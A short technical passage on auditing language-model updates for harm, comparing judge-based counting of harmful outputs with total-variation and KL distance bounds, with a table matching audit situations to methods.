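Counting harmful outputs covers only harms that someone has defined and a judge can recognise, whereas a distance bound also limits the increase in harms that nobody has defined. In the small-update case, a TV of at most 0.029 means that the probability of any kind of harm rose by no more than 2.9 percentage points, though an increase of that size could be disastrous for serious harms.

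The two methods can share most of their work, because a judge can label the same answers that an auditor samples to estimate KL(P1‖P0) or TV. For a small update, it makes sense to do both.

| Question or situation | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the updated model give a known kind of harmful answer? | Count, with an exact binomial limit | A reliable judge, and about 3/r harmless answers to show a rate below r |
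| Did a large safety fine-tune reduce harm? | Count before and after | Judge calibration on both models |
| Could a small update have increased a harm that nobody has named? | Estimate TV, or δ for an ε fixed in advance | Token probabilities from both models |
| Did a small update really remove a behaviour? | Count, and check the count against the exact floor from KL | A measured p0 and a trustworthy KL |
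| The auditor has only text from the model | Count | A reliable judge |
| A given prompt draws harmful answers too rarely to count | Importance sampling | Model weights, and treating the result as an estimate, not a limit |
| Even one harmful answer in a million is too many | A decoding method that caps probability ratios | A comparison model that almost never gives such answers |
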